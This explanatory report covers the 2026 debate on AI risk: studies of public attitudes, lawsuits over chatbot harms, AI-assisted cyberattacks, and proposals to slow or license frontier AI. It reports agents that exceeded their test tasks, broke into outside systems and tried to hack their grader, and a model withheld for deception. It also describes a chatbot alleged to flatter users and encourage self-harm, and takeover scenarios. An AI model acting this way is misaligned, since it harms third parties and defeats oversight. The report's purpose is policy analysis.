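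Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions: one group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers took the headlines from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

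Participants then rated various outcomes. "Capability" meant how likely AI was to cause a problem or be able to cause it, "likelihood" meant the chance of the problem happening within ten years, and "impact" meant how significant it would be. Hoes and Gilardi added likelihood and impact in the second experiment because they realized the capability question mixed the two together.

The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

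| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
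| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential risks. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks also rose, though only one of these increases was clearly larger than chance would explain. In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of both kinds of harm about equally.

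The only hint of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not reappear in the larger third experiment, where the unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any real fall among those participants was probably small. But the third experiment included no Britons, and the published results don't show whether British participants caused the fall in the second.

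The experiments are good evidence against the idea that worry about one danger automatically reduces worry about another. They can't show what happens when an editor has room for only one story, because the comparison group read nothing. An article about extinction may then replace one about wrongful arrests, leaving readers unaware of that harm. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, and years of coverage might have a different effect.

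They provide even less evidence about governments. Legislators can share the public's concern about discrimination and still spend their only committee hearing on superintelligence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see AI, notes that the results do not establish what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Finding out would require records of budgets and hearings, and a way to estimate what officials would otherwise have done.

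Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns centered on extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern. If so, people who fear an AI takeover have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

### Present harms in 2026

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their central claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. The courts have yet to decide on these allegations,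 but they concern identifiable people. Florida had already sued in June, and there had been dozens of private suits.

Seven of the eight attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, so concern about present harms extends beyond the academics who started the dispute. The states also raise concerns from both sides of that dispute. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of hurting children and of enabling AI agents that hack.

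Cyberattacks show how quickly a forecast can turn into a present harm. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that at the beginning of November, British officials had seen a surge in newly discovered software flaws but had not yet seen attackers exploit more of them. Three weeks later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that attackers were using familiar weaknesses, and that AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

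A government that dealt only with harms it could already count would not have started preparing until the autumn, when the attacks were under way. This supports acting on forecasts, at least when the forecasters can see the evidence building up. It supports acting on forecasts of an AI takeover less strongly, because hackers were already attacking computers before AI made it easier.

### The agents that went beyond their tasks

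In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had gone beyond their assigned tasks during tests and broken into other organizations' computer systems. Meta reported a similar case in early August. Veiga notes that people had switched off some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

Reuters' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering ‘unprecedented’ breach* (2026) used the word "rogue", which suggests a rebellion. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected the word in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (2026). He thought OpenAI's agent did what it was told to do and cheated to complete its task.

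These incidents illustrate both sides' concerns. Gebru and colleagues would ask who removed the safeguards and who should compensate the organizations that were broken into. Researchers who fear a takeover would point out that the agents pursued a goal by means their developers had not intended, which is what this debate means by misalignment. These accounts are compatible, since a company can be to blame for running an agent without safeguards even if the agent's behavior is also a warning about more capable ones.

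The incidents are weaker evidence for the later steps towards a takeover. An agent that cheats on a test is overdoing its assignment, whereas Agent-4 in *AI 2027* has aims of its own and hides them. Veiga cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found early signs of some abilities needed for a loss of control, but not at a dangerous level. The report predates the July incidents.

### Measures that serve both aims

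Four kinds of measure would have helped with the July incidents and would also help with harms such as those in the state lawsuits.

| Measure | Against present harms | Against loss of control | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Regulators can see that many users have suffered the same harm. | Regulators hear of agents that exceed their tasks while the damage is still small. | A system that hides its aims well may cause no incidents. |
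| Outside testing | Testers can find discrimination or dangerous advice. | Testers can look for deception and sabotage. | The two kinds of test need different experts. |
| Security | Hospitals and firms are harder for criminals to attack. | Agents have fewer ways into other systems, and thieves have fewer ways to steal models. | Replacing old systems is slow and expensive. |
| Liability | Victims can get compensation, so companies have a reason to check their products. | Companies have a reason to contain agents during tests. | No company could pay for a global catastrophe. |

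Brauner and Chan give outside audits as an example of this overlap, since auditors have already exposed bias in facial recognition and could also look for systems that undermine human control. After the July disclosures, METR carried out a short independent investigation of the agents' behavior in the OpenAI case. Security has the broadest appeal of the four. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) calls for urgent investment in resilience against ordinary attackers, and the same work would also help against a misaligned agent.

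Liability is the least balanced way to address both present harms and extinction risk. It suits harms that are frequent and small enough for a court to handle, but the threat of a lawsuit is no further deterrent to a company that already risks destroying itself along with everyone else.

### Measures that compete

Other measures address only one of the two problems. Developers can remove biased and abusive material from training data, which may make a chatbot less likely to insult people. Swoboda and colleagues point out that on some accounts of existential risk this would do nothing to reduce the risk, because the danger comes from goals that a system acquires later. On those accounts, cleaning data takes time from work on existential risk, such as research on detecting hidden goals, and vice versa.

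Expertise may be scarcer than money. METR's assessment of Anthropic alone took a small team eleven weeks, and it mainly covered one question. If a government hired those people to investigate chatbots, fewer would be left to look for sabotage. Training more experts would ease the shortage, but only after some years.

The two aims sometimes conflict directly. Gebru and colleagues want companies to publish the design of their models so that outsiders can trace harm to its source. People who fear an AI race want the same details kept secret, because publishing them could help a rival catch up. Confidential access for regulators and independent testers would partly satisfy both demands, but the public would then have to trust the testers, as it has to trust METR about the evidence Anthropic redacted.

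Political attention is the hardest resource to divide, but present and future harms don't always compete for it. The eight states sued under existing consumer protection laws, so they took no time from Congress, where bills on the most advanced models are pending. Courts and existing agencies can handle many present harms this way if they have enough staff. Consumer protection laws offer little defense against an AI system that escapes its developers' control, so that danger is a better reason to use lawmakers' time than to take money from consumer protection offices.

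## The 2026 proposals to slow or license frontier AI

The bills before Congress deal with "frontier" AI, the most capable models of the day. They are among the measures that companies, researchers and governments proposed in 2026 to keep AI under human control. Because there is no agreed probability of disaster, each proposal needs its own rule for what triggers it and who decides. The proposals also differ in how much harm a false alarm would do and how long they take to work.

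### A resignation and a call to slow down

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. Veiga reports that Coxon put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10% and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A researcher can resign immediately and without anyone's permission, but the company then continues its work with one fewer employee who is worried about the risk. A resignation therefore reduces the risk only if it persuades other people to act.

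Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for the whole industry to slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was OpenAI's July incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to hack the system that graded it. He feared that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage.

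Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly, so researchers would have had little to study. They have plenty to study in today's models, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. On this reasoning, a delay becomes more valuable as AI gets closer to the dangerous level, but competitors also have more to lose by accepting one.

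Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries would agree to limit the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He called this "pacing the frontier", a phrase from a July statement. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed the statement, according to Representative George Whitesides's office.

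### What a two-week wait achieves

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal "speed limit" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while again rejecting a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it. In the meantime, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this delay could grow. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

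Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He calculates that if an AI nobody can stop is six model generations away, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay it by 84 days. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop.

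Häggström acknowledges that even 84 days overstates the delay, because the company can continue its research with the previous model during each wait. Suppose a new model would make research 25% faster than the old one. In 14 days, the old model would do work that would take the new one about 11 days, so a 14-day wait would delay progress by only about three days. A 90-day wait would delay it by 18 days.

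The wait is more useful for inspection, because people could look for warning signs like Agent-4's before a model can influence its successor. Two weeks is short for that, since METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, about as long as the legal wait Amodei proposes.

A false alarm would cost Anthropic little, and investors seem to agree. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. But Anthropic alone decides whether to continue the experiment, and it will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. Häggström objects that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

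### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic already had a trigger for this kind of danger. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about how it handles the risks of its models, contains a threshold called "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra explains that under the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
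- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In early November, the company told investors in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's study a few days later, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it.

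METR's figures are inconclusive. Its estimate of a doubling is rough, and METR compared the past year with the one before, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate of the earlier period, which could have been higher. The AI Futures Project estimates AI's own contribution at a factor of 1.7, which is less than a doubling. But the policy can be read as requiring only that AI plausibly be the main cause of a doubling, and on that reading Cotra has a good case, especially since the policy also counts progress that Anthropic expects.

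The dispute shows how hard it is to use an estimated rate as a trigger. The company measures the rate, interprets the wording and decides whether it has crossed the line, even though it has financial reasons to prefer a particular answer. Outside measurement would help. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill that Whitesides's office describes as a response to the July statement, would have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own. This monitoring would warn officials of danger but would not by itself slow AI development.

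### Withheld models and outside evaluators

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

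If the alarm was false, OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales, a small loss for a precaution that took effect immediately. But OpenAI designed the tests, set the standard and judged the result. A company that withholds a model can also still use it for its own research, which is where most of the danger in *AI 2027* arises.

Outside evaluators could watch that internal use. Amodei took the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in mid-November, describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, although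 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The comparison with banking makes oversight of the AI companies look stronger than it is, because a bank can't withdraw its supervisor's access and the supervisor can order changes. In September a coalition of advocacy groups, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), wrote to the Senate that voluntary transparency extends only as far as the companies allow (ARI, 2026). The groups asked for mandatory, independent audits and for safety standards set by the government.

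The White House chose a voluntary arrangement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) The companies have until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and standards for keeping AI under control and reviews by company boards should follow in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). This is fast for a government, but the accord is weak because the companies choose the auditors and nothing forces them to act on what the auditors find.

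### Stop until the doors are locked

Constantin reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI companies should immediately stop improving their training algorithms until their security can prevent theft. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to steal most of their work on algorithms. He thinks fixing this would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve.

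Christiano argues that the companies might later need to stop for safety reasons, and that weak security now makes this harder. If an adversary had already stolen their methods, it could race ahead once they stopped.

This trigger has an advantage over most of the others, because people can check whether intruders got in without agreeing on the probability of an AI takeover. A false alarm would still slow progress considerably. In Cotra's simple model, progress would fall to between a sixth and a quarter of its present pace if Anthropic's algorithms stopped improving while training compute kept growing. Customers could keep using existing models, and better security would be worth having even if the fear of a takeover proved unfounded.

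Christiano admits that few people share his view, though he thinks a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one. Security also solves only part of the problem, because it helps prevent a model from being stolen but doesn't improve the model's goals.

### Plan A, a negotiated slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer delay. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* describes how the United States and China could agree to ban intelligence explosions, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), of the 80,000 Hours podcast, discussed the plan with Daniel Kokotajlo in July. He summarized it in four principles:

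- **Buy time.** AI research continues at an ordinary pace, with progress every year but no explosion.
- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish how they train their models, so outsiders can spot unsafe practices. Customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so that no small group controls all the most capable systems.
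- **Keep it reversible.** If the deal collapses, the parties destroy the data centers built since it began.

The fourth principle addresses the compute overhang that worried OpenAI in 2023. A race that resumed later could use ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as one today. Destroying the new data centers would return everyone roughly to where they started, but a government would have to keep its promise to destroy extremely valuable property just as its rival became a threat again.

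Each country would regulate its own companies and check on the others. By the plan's estimate, about 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centers that countries could declare. Monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion at first and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center. According to the plan, a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up.

Checking may therefore be affordable, but reaching an agreement is harder. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". He defends the plan because he considers every alternative worse. He thinks that without it, AIs would more likely than not turn against people.

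Kokotajlo doesn't expect a few months to be enough, because some failures stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. Companies might have to stop several times and restart training with a different design. He doubts that human researchers could solve alignment on their own in ten years, but thinks that large numbers of trustworthy human-level AIs might then do it within a few more years. The plan therefore depends on aligning those AIs first.

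The interview discussed an American president deciding on Plan A in 2028 or 2029, but the group later forecast, in November, that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before then, in 2027. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowdown, before the international agreement.

### Three bills and different burdens of proof

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main AI bills in the US Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

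| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests models** | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators working inside companies |
| **When the government can stop a model** | When it judges the model dangerous | When it refuses the approval that every advanced model needs before release | When the model seems unacceptably dangerous before release, or in an emergency |
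| **Main difference from the others** | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Limits on the pace of development, and liability for unintended actions that harm others |
| **Status in early December 2026** | Revised bill, without its former Republican co-leader | New bill | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |

Under MONITOR, a company has to wait for a license, which puts the burden of proof on the company and delays every model, even safe ones. Under a power to block, the burden is on officials, because a model goes ahead unless they find a reason to stop it. A license therefore makes more sense if missing one dangerous model would be far worse than delaying many safe ones, while a power to block makes more sense if officials can recognize danger in time. Hashim and colleagues write that MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already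 does.

The SAFE AI Act deals most directly with a fast takeoff. Its evaluators would test a model before the company uses it internally, and shelving a public release does not prevent that use. CAISI could also limit how quickly abilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, adds that companies would face civil penalties and that the emergency power would apply to models posing a "serious and immediate danger".

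None of the three proposals is law. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill it hasn't passed by then. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes how the first version of FRONTIER went from discussion draft to formal bill in only seven weeks, but it still hadn't passed by December.

### The criticism of Anthropic's bill

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Headlines focused on its definition of catastrophic risk. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) put the threshold at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The same numbers appear in the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), so they did not originate with Anthropic.

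The rules about evidence deserve more criticism. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court. The judge would decide without deferring to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill doesn't require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

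The draft thus accounts for the harm from a false alarm but not the harm from a missed danger. It would reverse Sunstein's advice to pay somewhat more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe. A court case might also take too long if takeoff is fast.

Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, and the Commerce Department could never set its own standards for what counts as a safe model. Only a new act of Congress could strengthen the rules, even if AI changed quickly.

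Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the July version of FRONTIER on security, AI systems that escape containment, and automated AI research. ARI objected that FRONTIER would override state laws immediately, while the market of private auditors meant to replace them would take years to set up. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs called the draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. By the end of November, the company's public position had changed considerably. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Amodei also wants the speed limit written into law. Lawmakers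 can hold Anthropic to these statements when it presents its next draft.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would seek the compact during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

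Burnham's rule would apply at all times, not only after an alarm. Promising to keep humans in control would do little harm if the danger proves imaginary, but it may also achieve little. In *AI 2027*, people formally supervise systems whose work they can no longer follow, so a compact would have to specify what an overseer must be able to understand and stop. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September. Britain could therefore wait for other countries before making rules it could make alone.

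### Objections to slowing down

Many people object that if American companies paused and Chinese ones didn't, the pause might only change who builds the most dangerous systems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and may steal American companies' methods, so slower American progress would slow China too. Amodei also favors keeping export controls on chips, and thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

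The reply is strongest for a short pause by a leader whose rivals depend on its discoveries. It weakens as the pause goes on, because a rival with enough chips can begin to make its own. Plan A therefore needs China's agreement, while a 90-day wait may not. The better security Christiano demands would help with either plan, because rivals could steal less from a company while it waits.

Rules may also entrench the companies that already lead. A large company can afford lawyers and evaluators more easily than a small one, and a license would protect it from newcomers. Several proposals try to avoid this by exempting smaller developers. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a June draft of the federal rules covered only companies with more than $50 million in revenue. According to *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), the strictest rules in that Californian bill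 apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. Such limits protect small companies, but as algorithms improve, an exempt company could eventually build something dangerous.

Kokotajlo answers this objection by arguing that slowing the leaders would protect competition, because it gives the others time to catch up. He thinks the greatest danger to competition is an intelligence explosion inside one company. His argument is plausible for rules that restrain only the leaders, but much less so for a license that newcomers also need.

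Some sceptics distrust the warnings themselves. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the warnings can read as a business strategy for a company that continues to race. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said the big companies were joining a "hype train". The leaked bill also gives a reason to distrust Anthropic's proposals, but it proposed weaker regulation than Congress was already considering, which one would not expect from a company trying to burden its rivals with rules.

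The last main objection is that a slowdown would delay AI's benefits. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later. A rough upper limit on the deaths caused by delay comes from assuming that superintelligence would end all deaths on the day it arrived. Each day of delay would then lead to about 170,000 deaths, and a 90-day delay to 15 million, or 0.18% of the people now alive. That delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.18 percentage points.

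Delaying superintelligence from 2027 to 2040 would result in about 800 million deaths on the same assumption, nearly 10% of humanity. By Kokotajlo's estimates, Plan A would cut the risk from more than 50% to about 15%, which would easily justify the delay. By the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, even removing the entire risk would justify only about six months of delay. The calculation overstates the deaths from Plan A's delay, because AI as good as the best human experts would arrive in the mid-2030s and could do much of the medical research. Kokotajlo expects economic output to double every year at that stage, and thinks that even AI frozen at its present level would transform society as much as the internet did.

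### Will the rules arrive before the AI?

The proposals that would do the most generally take the longest to start.

| Response | When it could begin to work |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | When Anthropic next finishes training a model that advances the frontier |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Early 2027 |
| Main pacing rules in California's SB 27 | 1 April 2027, if the bill passes in time |
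| Christiano's stop | As soon as companies agree, though better security would take months |
| Emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act | Almost as soon as the bill becomes law |
| Most other measures in the SAFE AI Act | 18 months after the bill becomes law |
| Manchester Compact | During 2027, if governments agree |
| Plan A | 2028 or 2029, when a president might choose it |

Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, the inspectors and safety standards would come after the systems they are meant to control. If the expert panel's median of 2050 is closer, an 18-month wait is harmless and gives officials time to write better rules.

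The emergency power partly closes this gap, but officials need evidence to use it. For the first 18 months, the Commerce Secretary could stop a model but would have no government evaluators inside the companies to identify which one to stop. The outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could provide some of that evidence if their contracts allowed them to alert the government directly. Redactions that only inconvenience outside readers would be much more serious if they kept an urgent warning from an official who could act on it.

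Congress could shorten the 18 months, though some of the preparation is unavoidable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found a similar problem in OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, whose main requirements, including audits and evaluations of severe risks, depended on methods that don't exist yet. Putting a law into effect sooner would not create those methods, but CAISI and the outside evaluators could begin developing them before any bill passes.

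SB 27 is meant to move faster by using rules that require less judgment. It would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for frontier research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research, a delay that resembles Amodei's speed limit. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge whether a model is aligned, although companies might dispute which work counts as research. Legislators introduced the bill only in early December and would have to pass it within four months to meet its start date. Lifland and colleagues support it and disclose that they advised one of its sponsoring organizations.

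Quick measures can also give slower ones time to take effect. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. If a limit on research computing delayed a superhuman AI researcher by a year, the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would be more likely to be in place first, even if the limit were too crude to keep for long.
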